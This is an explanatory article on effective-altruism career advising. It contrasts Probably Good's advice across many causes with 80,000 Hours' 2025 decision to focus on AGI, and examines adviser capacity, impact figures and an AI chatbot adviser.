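# Probably Good's career advising and the debate over focusing on AI safety

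## Free career advising in effective altruism and who provides it

Probably Good is a nonprofit that gives free one-on-one career advice to people who want to do good through their work, whichever problem they choose. It is one of more than a dozen such advisers in or near effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and act on the ways of helping others that do the most good. The largest of these advisers, 80,000 Hours, announced in March 2025 that it would focus its proactive effort on helping the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI means AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of mental work. Since then, people in the movement have argued over whether career advice should concentrate on AI or stay open to many problems.

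### Careers as a way to do good

Effective altruists group the world's problems into broad cause areas, such as global health, animal welfare, biosecurity (protection against pandemics and biological weapons) and AI safety (technical research and policy work to reduce the risks of advanced AI), and compare them. In its strategy statement, 80,000 Hours (2026) names three criteria: a problem's importance, its tractability (how far extra work would help) and its neglectedness (how few people already work on it).

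80,000 Hours is named after the number of hours in a career of 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. It calls a career a person's best opportunity to have a positive impact. In its strategy statement, it argues that many people want to do good and spend a huge part of their time at work, and that careers differ enormously in how much good they do, yet ordinary career advice rarely compares them on that basis. It concludes that advice which does make the comparison can move people towards bigger problems, and that few others offer it.

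Hardly anyone would dispute the first two steps. The argument depends on how large the differences between careers are, and on whether a conversation changes what people go on to do. Most of the evidence about the effect of these conversations comes from the advisers themselves. 80,000 Hours reports that 76% of the people it advised said they had changed their plans to something of higher impact, but they may not have changed jobs yet, and some would have changed course anyway. The relevant measure is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened with the advice and what would have happened without it.

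Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work improving the lives of farmed animals, has reported more modest results. One of its staff gave figures for 2024 in a comment on *Why you should apply for career advising*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (the movement's main discussion site). The organisation had held 100 calls and knew of eight career changes so far. The commenter described the eight as quite high-impact changes in which the organisation had played a notable part. If that is right, eight changes may still be a good result for 100 hour-long calls.

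### What a free call involves

The advice is free to clients because donors fund it. At 80,000 Hours, applicants start by filling out a form, which takes about ten minutes. The head of its advising team said in the Forum thread *Should EA group organisers still recommend 80k advising* that the form's only two substantive questions are which problems the applicant thinks are most pressing and which careers they are considering.

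80,000 Hours looks for advising applicants who make social impact one of their main career goals, think about it analytically, already know the basic ideas and could excel in a demanding career, according to its page *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*. It also looks for interest in the problems it ranks highest, above all AI. An automated system first reviews applications using criteria that staff developed from more than 20,000 applications they had read by hand. When 80,000 Hours is highly confident that the system's decision matches staff judgement, the decision may stand without a person looking at it. Another of its advising pages, *Talk through what's happening in AI*, adds a preference for people who can make a big difference soon, which often means at least five years of work experience.

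Accepted applicants write a preparation document before the call, covering how they define positive impact, which areas they want to work on and which careers appeal to them. 80,000 Hours says that this hour or so of writing consistently ranks among the most valuable parts of advising. On the video call, the adviser tests the person's reasoning, suggests roles and offers introductions to employers, funders or possible collaborators. 80,000 Hours counted over 1,500 introductions in one year. Afterwards, the client can join a Slack group of former advisees. Advisers sometimes stay in touch, but many people have only one call.

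Probably Good works in much the same way. *Why you should apply for career advising* is a post by a client who was sceptical at first, having failed to get advising on an earlier attempt, and who found the reflection document boring to fill in. In a call of less than an hour, the adviser raised points that the client would probably not have thought of alone, and helped with contacts. The client wrote the post soon after the call, so it is good evidence of what a call feels like but no evidence of how advising affects a career.

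When 80,000 Hours turns down applicants, it often suggests someone else to talk to or something to read. They can also apply again or use its AI adviser, a chatbot that needs no application.

### Why calls are scarce

Each advising call takes up an adviser's time, whereas a website can serve more readers with almost no extra work, and there are too few advisers to meet demand. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported 909 applications and 284 calls for 2020, or about three applications per call, and 9,444 applications and 1,317 calls for 2024, or about seven per call. The number of calls had hardly changed since 2022. These ratios are only a rough guide to anyone's chance of acceptance, since one year's applicants may have their calls in the next. The organisation named staffing as its main bottleneck. It also raised its bar for accepting people, which cut the number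 of calls by about a fifth.

Good advisers are hard to find and expensive. According to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025, the organisation had four advisers, who together aimed for roughly 300 calls in the first quarter of 2026, or about six a week each. The team had run three multi-day assessments of candidates in the last quarter of 2025, had so far signed on one new adviser, and was looking for up to three more in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Open position* asks for someone who can hold 10 to 12 conversations a week and whom a specialist in AI safety, AI policy or biosecurity would take seriously, and offers £105,000 to £125,000 a year in London. At six calls a week, pay alone would come to roughly £350 to £420 a call.

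Smaller providers have even less staff time and money to spare. High Impact Professionals (HIP), which helps mid-career and senior people move into high-impact work, ran all its programmes in 2025 with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff. It depends on a grant from Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, to operate for two more years.

Choosing a cause involves a tradeoff in advising that it doesn't involve on a website, because an adviser can't spend the same hour with someone who wants to work on AI and someone who wants to work on malaria.

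### Cause-impartial, cross-cause and cause-pluralist

An adviser is cause-impartial if it chooses causes only by how much good people can do by working on them. Such an adviser can still end up with a single cause, as 80,000 Hours nearly has. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives 80,000 Hours' "cause-impartial goal of doing the most good" as its reason for putting AI first. The organisation's strategy statement adds that its priorities would change if it stopped believing that making advanced AI go well was the most pressing problem.

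"Cross-cause" describes an advising service that helps clients work in any of several cause areas. Probably Good is the clearest example. In *Relaunching our 1-1 career advising service*, it invited people at every career stage who wanted to have a positive impact "across a range of cause areas". Its staff could offer this service and still privately think that one cause matters far more than the rest.

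Cause-pluralists think career advising should continue to cover several cause areas. When 80,000 Hours announced its change of strategy on the Forum, it expected objections from people who preferred its old practice of covering many causes, "irrespective of their views about AI". Those people are cause-pluralists about advising. They may be as impartial as 80,000 Hours if they think covering several causes will do the most good, in which case the two sides share a goal and disagree about how to reach it.

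### The 2025 map of advisers

Until 2025 the advisers had little to do with one another. In late spring of that year some of them set up the Career Advising Meta Forum, a working group open to organisations in or near effective altruism that hold at least 50 one-on-one career conversations a year. By September it had met three times. Advisers at the movement's London conference drew up an overview of who was doing what, which two members of the group then expanded and edited. The resulting post, *EA Career Advising Ecosystem Mapping* (Hautala and JDBauman, 2025), describes 17 organisations and gives yearly numbers of advisees for all but one.

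They warn that the list is neither authoritative nor exhaustive. When a reader asked how likely it was to be complete, JDBauman replied only that they expected to update it about once a year. The post does not explain how each organisation counted its advisees, and some of the figures are clearly forecasts. The Career Advising Meta Forum's list also names several other advisers, including AI Safety Quest, EA Finland and EA Australia, but gives no figures for them.

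The five most relevant providers include two not yet mentioned, Successif and Consultants for Impact. Successif advises experienced professionals who want to move into AI safety, and Consultants for Impact advises current and former business consultants across several causes.

| Provider | Focus | Advisees a year | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Risks from advanced AI; also pandemics, animal welfare and other top problems | 1,400–1,600 | 1,500 |
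| Probably Good | Cross-cause, principles-first | about 500 (uncertain, growing) | 500 |
| Consultants for Impact | Several causes | 350–400 | 375 |
| Successif | AI safety, both policy and technical | 300–400 | 350 |
| Animal Advocacy Careers | Farmed animals | 275–300 | 287.5 |

"Principles-first" means promoting the ideas and methods of effective altruism without a fixed view of which cause matters most. "Cause-neutral" has more than one meaning in this field. Hautala and JDBauman use it for Magnify Mentoring, which runs six-month mentorships for people from under-represented groups, apparently because it takes people from any cause. 80,000 Hours uses it to mean that it would switch causes if the evidence changed.

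If 80,000 Hours and Successif count as the AI-focused providers, their share of the five midpoints is

(1,500 + 350) ÷ (1,500 + 500 + 375 + 350 + 287.5) = 1,850 ÷ 3,012.5, or about 61%.

Using the ends of the ranges instead of the midpoints puts the AI-focused share between 59% and 64%. Including the other eleven organisations with figures changes it more. These are mostly national groups and networks for particular professions or communities, and together they add about 1,500 advisees, which lowers the AI-focused share to 1,850 out of roughly 4,500, or 41%. Which figure is fairer depends on whether a thesis mentorship or a conversation with a national group is a substitute for a call with a full-time career adviser. 80,000 Hours is the largest provider on either count, with half of the five providers' advisees and a third of the total.

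Some of the yearly figures look high compared with the organisations' own records. 80,000 Hours held 1,317 calls in 2024. Animal Advocacy Careers held 100 that year and was aiming for 200 in 2025, well short of 275. Successif's *Challenges from career transitions* (July 2025) reports more than 400 sessions with more than 200 people, apparently over its whole history, so the figure of 300 to 400 a year may be a count of sessions or a target. But the errors are in the same direction on both sides. With 1,317 for 80,000 Hours and 200 each for Successif and Animal Advocacy Careers, the share among the five is 59%.

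A more serious weakness is that the sum counts every 80,000 Hours call as a call about AI. The head of its advising team said in the Forum thread that it still planned to talk to people considering any of its top problems, including animal welfare, but with a higher bar for applicants not mainly interested in AI. Another commenter there said that "all roads here lead to AI" and would send 80,000 Hours only people who leaned towards AI or might suit the work. The 2026 job advertisement describes the conversations as largely about AI safety, with a smaller proportion about biosecurity, nuclear risk and other areas. 80,000 Hours gives no percentage. If a fifth of its advisees were mainly interested in something else, the 61% would fall to 51%. In the other direction, cross-cause advisers see many people who want to work on AI, and the AI-focused total includes none of those calls.

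Successif works with people over several sessions throughout a career change, while 80,000 Hours typically offers one call, so counting advisees understates Successif's share of advisers' time.

The same person may also be counted more than once. When a Forum reader asked whether to apply to Probably Good, 80,000 Hours or both, Probably Good recommended both. The sceptical client described earlier also had a place with Magnify Mentoring. Probably Good (2026) says in *We grew ~10x last year* that it sometimes gives people a broad view across causes and then refers them to a specialist organisation. Someone referred this way for AI safety could be counted by both Probably Good and Successif, so the five main providers' total of about 3,000 advisees represents fewer than 3,000 different people.

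## Probably Good: advice open to every cause area

### Founding and the first advising service

Omer and Sella Nevo, brothers who had co-founded Effective Altruism Israel and given career advice locally for several years, announced Probably Good on 6 November 2020. After 80,000 Hours published a post about gaps it saw in career advice, the brothers had contacted it to ask how a new organisation could fill some of them. In the announcement, they wrote that they had long felt the need for "a more generalist careers organization than 80,000 Hours", one that could also help people who didn't suit 80,000 Hours' priority areas.

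The founders planned to fit their guidance to each person's values, circumstances and motivations. If a recommendation depended on an unsettled philosophical or empirical question, they would explain which assumptions made the career look promising. They would not be agnostic where the evidence was well established, and they would follow a client's preferences only as far as their own principles allowed. One of those principles was to do as much good as possible, which is hard to combine with agnosticism when a client prefers a cause that the adviser thinks matters much less. The founders dealt with this by counting incremental progress, and expected part of their impact to come from moving people one step towards a more impactful career, even if that step didn't lead to the most important problem.

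The founders also covered many causes as an experiment, hoping to learn where the most people were going without advice. They were open to specialising later. One idea was to become a "router", helping people with early decisions and then referring them to experts.

In an early planning document, Probably Good gave unmet demand as a reason to offer one-on-one calls. The year before, 80,000 Hours had received hundreds more requests than it could handle, and its queue was several months long even though it wasn't promoting the service. Probably Good's founders expected that many of those applicants would fall outside 80,000 Hours' priorities but still benefit from a call. They did not plan to offer calls on a large scale in the short term.

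Probably Good advertised for an adviser in October 2022, and *Probably Good launches improved website & 1-on-1 advising* (2023) announced the official opening of the advising service on 16 May 2023. Vaishnav Sunil, who led the service, said in a comment that it would at first accept people of widely varying ages, experience and causes, and would use what it learned to decide whether to specialise. When another commenter asked how Probably Good differed from 80,000 Hours, Omer Nevo answered that it often focused on different causes, including global health and development, and was "a lot more uncertain about things", which affected its recommendations and the careers it was open to.

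### The pause and the relaunch

The first service was still taking applications on 13 November 2024, when Probably Good's *Interested in biosecurity* announced a two-month focus on that field. After 80,000 Hours changed its strategy in March 2025, a university group organiser asked in *Should EA group organisers still recommend 80k advising* where else to send students and noted that Probably Good seemed to have paused its calls. The pause therefore began in the intervening four or five months.

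Probably Good gave no reason for it, either when it relaunched the service or in its review a year later. In the relaunch post, it mentioned only "refining our approach and expanding our capacity". In the review, it said it had decided to stop the old programme and restart it "(almost) from scratch". This suggests that staff wanted to change the programme and not just expand it, but they didn't explain what they thought was wrong with it. A shortage of management time may have contributed. In April 2024, when Probably Good was looking for an executive director, it described its work so far as "bottlenecked by management capacity". Both founders had demanding jobs elsewhere when they started the organisation, Sella as head of Google's flood forecasting project and Omer as a vice-president at a cosmetics company. In late 2024 they moved to a new board, and Itamar Shatz, until then head of growth,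 became executive director.

Probably Good relaunched its advising on 18 April 2025, weeks after 80,000 Hours' announcement, though it had been preparing for months. It had received a large grant the previous September and was advertising for someone to lead its advising by December. It thanked 80,000 Hours for advice, "both now and earlier in the process", that had been instrumental in shaping the new programme, and did not present itself as a rival.

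A university organiser asked in a comment on the relaunch post whether the service could handle everyone finishing an introductory course, about 13 people a quarter at the University of Chicago. Probably Good replied that it currently could. According to *Scaling our one-on-one career advising* (2025), it had roughly doubled its advising capacity by 18 November, but that post doesn't give the number of calls before or after.

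### From application to follow-up

Applicants don't need a plan. Probably Good's *Personal Career Advising*, an undated page that may describe the earlier service, mentions students open to a broad range of careers and experienced professionals looking for projects that could use their expertise. It warns that the team is small and may not be able to meet everyone, but encourages people who are unsure to apply anyway. Neither this page nor the relaunch post gives selection criteria or an acceptance rate, so applicants have much less information about selection than they do at 80,000 Hours.

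Referrals may help. When a Forum user asked in May 2026 how to refer a candidate, Tom Rowlands, a senior adviser at Probably Good, suggested that the candidate name the user on the application form and promised to look out for it. He didn't say how much weight a referral carries.

Unlike 80,000 Hours, Probably Good doesn't look for advisers with standing among specialists. Its December 2024 job advertisement, *Groups and/or Advising Lead*, says that an adviser needn't be or become an expert, but should be interested enough in different causes and careers to learn what is needed to advise people well. It also asks for someone who appreciates that people balance impact against their circumstances and needs. Not requiring expertise makes it easier to staff a service for every cause, but the advice loses some depth.

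A call starts with the client's background, goals and uncertainties. The adviser then gives a view on the client's main questions, and together they work out next steps. Itamar Menuhin-Gruman, who teaches a career fellowship at Effective Altruism Israel and doesn't work for Probably Good, has written a guidebook for advisers, based largely on Probably Good's philosophy, that describes in more detail how such a call can go. Menuhin-Gruman (2026) explains in *We have a variety of resources aimed for job seekers* that the adviser spends almost half the time understanding what motivates the person, without offering any advice. For the next 20 to 30 minutes the two exchange ideas, asking of each one why it is exciting or why it is "way off", until they have several promising directions. They finish by agreeing on concrete actions, writing a summary together and scheduling a follow-up, and the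 adviser notes any introductions or resources they still have to provide. Menuhin-Gruman arrived at this method after a few dozen sessions, the first of which seemed to achieve nothing.

Daniel Barham, a former client, described something similar in a comment on the November 2025 post. He felt that the adviser had made a real effort to understand his values and priorities, "and to meet me where I am", and praised the tailored resources that followed. This is one client's account, and people who got little from a call are less likely to comment on an announcement.

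Rowlands' public answers also show how an adviser treats a client's choice of cause. In *AMA*, a July 2025 Forum thread in which career advisers took questions, a 52-year-old vet who wanted to end factory farming described earning about $400,000 a year for about 20 hours' work a week and giving away about $40,000 of it. The vet asked how much they would have to give for earning and donating to remain a better choice than starting or joining a charity. Rowlands declined to name a figure, because different organisations would value the vet's skills and money differently. Rowlands thought founding an effective organisation to tackle factory farming would probably do more good than the donations but would be more stressful, and suggested serving on charity boards as a less drastic option. Rowlands accepted the vet's cause and wish to avoid burnout, and didn't suggest looking at other problems.

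Another reply to the vet gave more detail on the economics of animal advocacy. It put the farmed-animal movement's total spending in 2020 at about $200 million and cited an estimate that each dollar spent on cage-free campaigns affects 9 to 120 years of chicken life. A generalist may not know such figures, which is a good reason for Probably Good to refer some clients to specialists.

### The $2 million grant and what followed

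Probably Good's expansion depends on one funder, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy when it made the grants. The first three totalled just over $1 million. Open Philanthropy's *Probably Good General Support 2024* (2024) reports a fourth, of $2 million over two years for general support. The foundation Good Ventures lists this grant under September 2024.

On 5 May 2026, Probably Good published highlights from an internal impact assessment in *We grew ~10x last year, and are now planning for the next 10x*. Over about a year and a half, it had helped more than 85 people move into impactful careers and more than 190 change their career plans. More than 380 people had taken a total of over 1,100 smaller steps, such as volunteering, donating, attending events or learning skills.

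The post doesn't specify what grew tenfold, but it gives growth multiples above ten for four measures. Dividing each figure by its multiple gives a rough starting value.

| Measure | Latest figure | Reported growth | Implied earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who moved into impactful careers | 85+ | 17x | about 5 |
| Job board clicks on roles, per year | 150,000+ | 38x | about 4,000 |
| Newsletter subscribers | 13,000+ | 29x | about 450 |
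| LinkedIn followers | 9,000+ | 20x | about 450 |

These starting points are very low. Probably Good had launched the job board only in May 2024. The increase from about five career changes to 85 is real, but the multiple is large mostly because there were so few before. The post doesn't give the length of the previous evaluation period, and the current one still had a few months to run, so the figures don't give an annual growth rate.

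The post reports two new advisers and more than 500 advising calls, but gives no growth multiple for advising. If all the calls took place after the relaunch, they averaged about nine a week, which roughly fits the 2025 map's figure of 500 advisees a year. The advisers had also spent a small part of their time on two other programmes. They recruited for 11 roles, sending employers more than 240 referrals, and ran 18 workshops with more than 380 participants. Probably Good paused both programmes to focus on advising, although it thought ambitious versions of them were probably worth pursuing.

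Probably Good planned to make advising quicker, offer clients more kinds of support, keep expanding the job board and recruit newsletter readers through paid and unpaid channels. The post sets no date for the next tenfold increase and doesn't say how the organization will measure it.

### How far to trust the impact figures

A commenter, Siobhan Ball, asked how Probably Good distinguished changes it caused from those that would have happened anyway. Probably Good replied that it asks people how likely they would have been to make the change without its services, and looks at their written notes and which services they used. It called the method "very much a work in progress".

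An assessment of this kind is good evidence of activity. Probably Good can count calls and clicks, and there is little reason to doubt that it is reaching far more people than in 2024. It can also establish that particular people changed jobs after using the service, and some of them can credibly say that a call gave them a new idea or contact. In the comments, for example, Aidan Alexander of FarmKind, which raises money for farmed animal charities, said that FarmKind's first hire had found the organization through Probably Good.

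The number of changes that Probably Good caused is much harder to establish. People are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done, and those who liked the service have a reason to give it too much credit. In *Probably Good's Quick takes*, its series of short Forum posts, Probably Good (2026) asked job board users to get in touch if they found work, and told them that even a short message "makes a huge difference to our ability to continue providing these services". The request was honest, but anyone who read it would know that a positive report would help keep the service going. Some people who changed careers because of Probably Good will never have told it, though, so the count of 85 could be either too high or too low.

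The post also leaves out what counts as an impactful career and whether the 85 has been discounted for changes that would have happened anyway. If someone had calls with both Probably Good and 80,000 Hours, both may count the same career change. A comparison between people who had a call and similar applicants who didn't would be much stronger evidence, and Probably Good could attempt one whenever it has more suitable applicants than places.

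If Probably Good spent the grant evenly and had no other income, it spent about $1.5 million over the year and a half, or roughly $17,600 for each of the 85 career changes. Whether that is good value depends on how large the changes were and how many would have happened without Probably Good.

Ball also asked what set Probably Good apart from other advisers, and it said that it covered a broader range of causes, audiences and services. When Ball asked how much time an organisation saves by hiring its director internally, Probably Good answered that the savings are often smaller than they look, because much of the hiring work is the same however many people apply. It added that an internal round makes little sense for a tiny organisation with only one or two possible candidates.

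### The mix of causes in practice

Probably Good has not published a breakdown of its advisees or the 85 career changes by cause, so readers have to judge its breadth mainly from the material it does publish and its job board.

Probably Good's guides cover a wide range of causes. In April 2025 it released *From biosecurity to mental health*, a set of overviews that also covered economic growth, effective giving and AI safety. Earlier material included a section on climate change and an interview about development economics. Probably Good published 20 Forum posts between December 2024 and early May 2026, none with AI in the title. Most are about finding work in any cause, such as how to get a job or what operations careers involve. The few that name a subject cover topics such as animal advocacy and malaria.

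Probably Good's job board listed more than 1,200 roles in January 2026 and more than 1,600 by the end of May. Probably Good said it wanted to include causes, regions and organisations that effective altruism might have under-represented. Conor Barnes of 80,000 Hours remarked in 2025 that the board leaned towards global health. This is one person's impression, but it fits what Omer Nevo had said about Probably Good's work two years earlier. In February 2026, Probably Good said it had written a separate introduction to farmed animals partly because they appeared so often on the board. It hasn't published each cause's share of the listings, but anyone can work it out from the public table it has offered since May 2026, which users can filter by cause.

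Probably Good also covers AI safety. The April 2025 overviews included an introduction to the field and a profile of careers in AI safety and governance. After the relaunch, a commenter reported having updated Probably Good's entry in an online directory of AI safety advisers, so people looking for help with AI careers may well find it there. In the July 2025 thread, Rowlands listed "some parts of AI safety" as an option for engineers, along with operations, founding charities, alternative proteins and international development. In an earlier comment, written while still working at Open Philanthropy, Rowlands cautioned experienced professionals that a finance background might suit someone to making AI safety grants, but that senior jobs can require detailed knowledge of competing strategies and the funding landscape, which may take much longer to acquire than newcomers expect.

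Probably Good's posts from January to May 2026 show no shift in emphasis towards AI. The closest to one is a short post of 26 May that introduces an article on the wider consequences of advanced AI. The post says that AI matching or exceeding human intelligence could "very plausibly" arrive within the next decade. It draws on work by the research organisation Forethought to suggest careers addressing problems beyond the usual concerns of AI safety, such as dangerous technologies arriving too fast to assess, small groups using AI to entrench their power, and the possible sentience of AI systems. It ends by inviting readers to explore the many other causes that Probably Good covers.

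## 80,000 Hours: the 2025 decision to focus on AGI

### The announcement and its reasons

80,000 Hours had ranked risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. On 20 March 2025, it and its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, announced on the Effective Altruism Forum that the organisation would put its proactive effort into helping people work on "safely navigating the transition to a world with AGI". Its existing material on other problems would stay online.

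80,000 Hours gave three reasons for focusing on AGI. First, it thought AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It based this on the speed of recent progress, the resources going into AI, public forecasts and the views of people inside AI companies. In the comments, Bowerman said AI would meet the threshold for AGI if it did at least as well as half of skilled adults, including at learning new skills. Second, governments and companies had not yet settled the laws and norms for AGI, so people who started soon could still influence them. Third, 80,000 Hours believed it could help more people use this opportunity, and that doing so was probably its best way to do good.

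These reasons for doing more about AI don't explain why 80,000 Hours should do less about everything else. The reason it gave for that was that it had too few writers and researchers to cover AI safety well, and wanted to do that first. It therefore made its largest changes where work on other causes took staff time away from AI.

The first reason still referred to AGI by 2030 when 80,000 Hours put the announcement on its own website in April 2025. After January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed this to the current wording, "within the next decade". It still considers AGI by 2030 plausible, but now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035, and gives neither period more than a 50% chance.

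In the announcement, 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the decision was a bet that might not pay off, and that not everyone trying to maximise the impact of their career should work on AI. It also acknowledged that other causes would become more neglected, because it would do little or no research into careers in them. It said it was glad that Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers existed, and suggested that someone start an advisory organisation for biosecurity or nuclear security. It planned to look for signs that the strategy was going wrong, but didn't yet say what they would be, and warned that it would need a lot of persuading to change course.

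### What changed in each programme

On 4 April, Bowerman gave more detail in a comment on 80,000 Hours' announcement, responding to questions put to 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which works on building the movement. Bowerman described the plans as tentative.

The largest change was to the podcast. About 40% of its main episodes over the previous two years had been about AI, and Bowerman expected about 80% from then on. Luisa Rodriguez, one of the hosts, counted about 12 AI episodes out of 38 in 2024, which she thought didn't match the urgency the team felt. If the podcast kept releasing 38 episodes a year, an 80% share would leave about eight for all other subjects, down from 26.

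The web team would stop writing new articles unrelated to AI safety. It could still cover problems that AI makes worse, such as the risk of engineered pandemics. New visitors would still start with the career guide, which teaches general principles for choosing a career. Bowerman thought the guide might bring up AI sooner, however. The edition that Penguin Random House was due to publish in May 2026 has two new chapters on AI, covering its effects on the job market and why 80,000 Hours considers it the most pressing issue facing society.

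On the job board, staff would slightly raise the standard for listing roles outside AI safety and automate more of the selection in global health, climate change and animal welfare. They would rely more on outside evaluators such as GiveWell, which recommends charities. They expected to list fewer of these roles and to miss some in fields without a good evaluator. Users clicked on the board's vacancies about 960,000 times in 2024, over six times the latest yearly figure for Probably Good's board, so even a slight change affects many job seekers. Conor Barnes, who works on the 80,000 Hours board, has recommended it to people who expect AI to transform the world in the coming years. He suggests that people without a firm view on timing will find more variety elsewhere.

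Two programmes had little to change. The headhunting team, which gives employers lists of possible candidates, already focused on AI because it lacked the capacity to do more. The video team was new and expected to focus on AI too.

Bowerman also expected the advisers to keep speaking to much the same kinds of people, though they might become more selective. For the last few years they had been choosing people for their interest in the organisation's top problems, especially AI. They referred promising applicants elsewhere when they knew less about the applicant's field.

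So the decision was more an acknowledgement that advising already concentrated on AI than a shift of calls from other causes. Noah Birnbaum, an organiser of the effective altruism group at the University of Chicago, wrote that even before the announcement the group had felt uncomfortable recommending the calls, because it presented them to students as good for every kind of effective altruist career while knowing that 80,000 Hours leaned heavily towards AI. When another reader asked whether the non-AI work could become a separate organisation, Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours replied that there was no separate part to spin off, because the new strategy continued the direction the organisation had taken for many years.

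Advising could still narrow indirectly. The website encourages readers to apply for a call, and a site with new articles only about AI will probably attract fewer people who want to work on malaria. The advisers have also started contacting talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon to offer them calls. Without a breakdown of calls by cause from before and after March 2025, it's impossible to tell how much difference this has made.

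### Fewer calls and more staff

The gap between applications and calls widened after 2021, according to yearly figures in 80,000 Hours' review of 2023 to mid-2025. The fourth column below divides calls by applications.

| Year | Applications | Calls | Calls per 100 applications | Average usefulness rating, 1–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31 | 5.91 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38 | 5.98 |
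| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25 | 5.88 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19 | 5.91 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14 | 6.03 |

Calls peaked in 2023 and fell by 13% the next year, so the decline began before the change of strategy. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours expected to hold about 1,400 calls that year. According to its half-year update, all four advisers met their targets in the last quarter of 2025. The target of roughly 300 calls for the following quarter amounts to about 1,200 a year, a fifth below the peak.

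The rest of the organisation was growing. 80,000 Hours as a whole had the equivalent of about 37 full-time staff and contractors in 2024, and reached 50 staff in early 2026. Only 12 of the 50 worked in career services, which runs the job board and headhunting as well as advising. Michelle Hutchinson, who had led advising, moved to the podcast, and Huon Porteous replaced her. The most visible growth was in video. The new channel's first long film, about a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, had over ten million views by May 2026.

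That month Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours advertised eight positions. A commenter asked why the organisation had only 50 staff after some 15 years. 80,000 Hours replied that not growing faster had probably been a mistake. It blamed overly cautious hiring, several changes of chief executive in a few years, and the work that recruitment requires of senior staff.

If 80,000 Hours fills all three adviser posts it advertised, the new advisers would add about 900 calls a year at the existing advisers' pace of about 75 each per quarter. They would add about 1,350 over a 45-week year, more than doubling the service, if each took the minimum of ten calls a week given in the job advertisement.

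### Where the impact figures come from

The main evidence on advising is what clients say about it. Their average rating has hardly changed since 2020, so they seem to have found the calls about as useful when there were 1,500 a year as when there were fewer than 300. Ratings don't show what clients did next, however. On its *Personalised career advice* page, 80,000 Hours reports that 95% of the people it has advised would recommend it to a friend and that 76% said they had changed their plans. It doesn't say how many people answered or how long after their calls it asked them.

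In *How do you decide who to advise?*, an older Forum discussion, an 80,000 Hours staff member described an annual impact review. More than 1,000 people answered its survey each year, and staff then contacted those who seemed to have made a significant change. They also followed up on earlier large changes, in some cases for years. This is a sensible use of time if a few careers account for most of the impact, as 80,000 Hours believes. But staff learn a lot about the apparent successes and very little about people who reported a small change or didn't answer.

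None of this includes a comparison with similar people who had no call. In its 2026 job advertisement, 80,000 Hours said a new adviser might work on impact evaluation, including analyses of whether advising was working, so it evidently still considers the question open.

The evidence for the job board is better because some of it comes from employers, who can confirm where a candidate came from. 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found jobs, volunteer projects or grants through the board in 2024, and thought the true number might be up to three times as high. It later surveyed 91 organisations and learned of about 181 more placements. Among the 45 organisations with usable answers, people from the job board made up about 21% of the top candidates, though the board was also sending more weak applicants than in 2024. Employers can't know whether the same people would have found the vacancies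 another way.

The headhunting team tries hardest to deal with this problem. In the first part of 2025, it counted 15 hires of people whom the employer hadn't been considering and who hadn't applied by another route. These cases are fairly good evidence that headhunting changed who got the job, but they don't show how much better each person was than the next candidate. From 2023 to the 2025 review, the team ran 491 searches and learned of only 24 placements on which it had some such effect, or about one for every 20 searches.

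In August 2026, Lucia De Santis reported that the team had helped place more than 40 people since 2025 and had run 187 searches for 79 organisations in the latest quarter. An AI system draws up a first list from a database of over 16,000 candidates, and a headhunter refines it. About half the people employers hired for these roles had never been in the database. De Santis didn't say whether the placements met the earlier, stricter test.

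Some evidence also comes from outside 80,000 Hours. In the 2024 EA Survey of people in effective altruism, 59% named 80,000 Hours as important for getting them involved, more than named anything else. When asked what had most influenced their ability to have a positive impact, 34% mentioned it, second only to personal connections. These answers cover everything 80,000 Hours does, not just advising, and come from people who joined the movement. They also predate the focus on AGI, so they can't show whether the change was a good idea.

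80,000 Hours admits that its 2025 review is more positive than a longer one would have been, partly because problems are harder to write about clearly. But it has acted on at least one disappointing result. It spent $4.8 million on online advertisements and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years, found that they weren't attracting its most promising users cheaply enough, and planned to cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million.

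### An AI adviser without an application

In late 2025, 80,000 Hours released a test version of a chatbot to try to ease the shortage of advisers by helping people prepare for calls and look for jobs. By July 2026 it was directing newcomers to the chatbot before a human adviser. On 3 September, *AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)* (Addison, Luca and colleagues, 2026) invited anyone to use the chatbot without applying.

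The chatbot runs on Claude Fable, a general-purpose model from Anthropic. The developers haven't retrained the model, but have given it detailed instructions, access to the job board and a memory of each user's plans. It can also email users about deadlines. The developers test it on imaginary users who correctly suspect a job is too big a stretch for now, to check that it doesn't respond with empty encouragement. JP Addison, who wrote the post, had still seen it give poorly calibrated answers and recommended discussing its conclusions with a friend or mentor.

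Users rated the chatbot 6.0 out of 7 on average, from 911 responses. Human calls averaged 6.03 in 2024, but the two figures aren't comparable because the chatbot asks for a rating after its fourth message. People who gave up sooner aren't included, and those who answer have had little time to act on the advice.

In Addison's experience, the chatbot will help someone find a job in animal welfare if they ask for one, but it will bring up AI safety if they ask which cause to choose. Each additional chat costs 80,000 Hours very little, so helping people across many causes is much cheaper by chatbot than through human advisers. The benefits are still uneven, because users can add their details to the headhunting database, and the headhunters recruit for organisations trying to make advanced AI go well.

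### The strategy since May 2026

80,000 Hours has kept its focus on AI. Its May 2026 strategy statement says that the most pressing problems "by a considerable margin" are existential-scale problems from advanced AI, meaning those that could end humanity or permanently take away its control over its future. It includes AI systems that seek power, small groups using AI to seize control, and biological threats that AI makes worse. 80,000 Hours expects that AI will probably be able to do most economically valuable mental work by 2040, and potentially much sooner. It chose a conservative date so that the statement wouldn't go out of date quickly. The strategy therefore no longer depends on AGI arriving by 2030.

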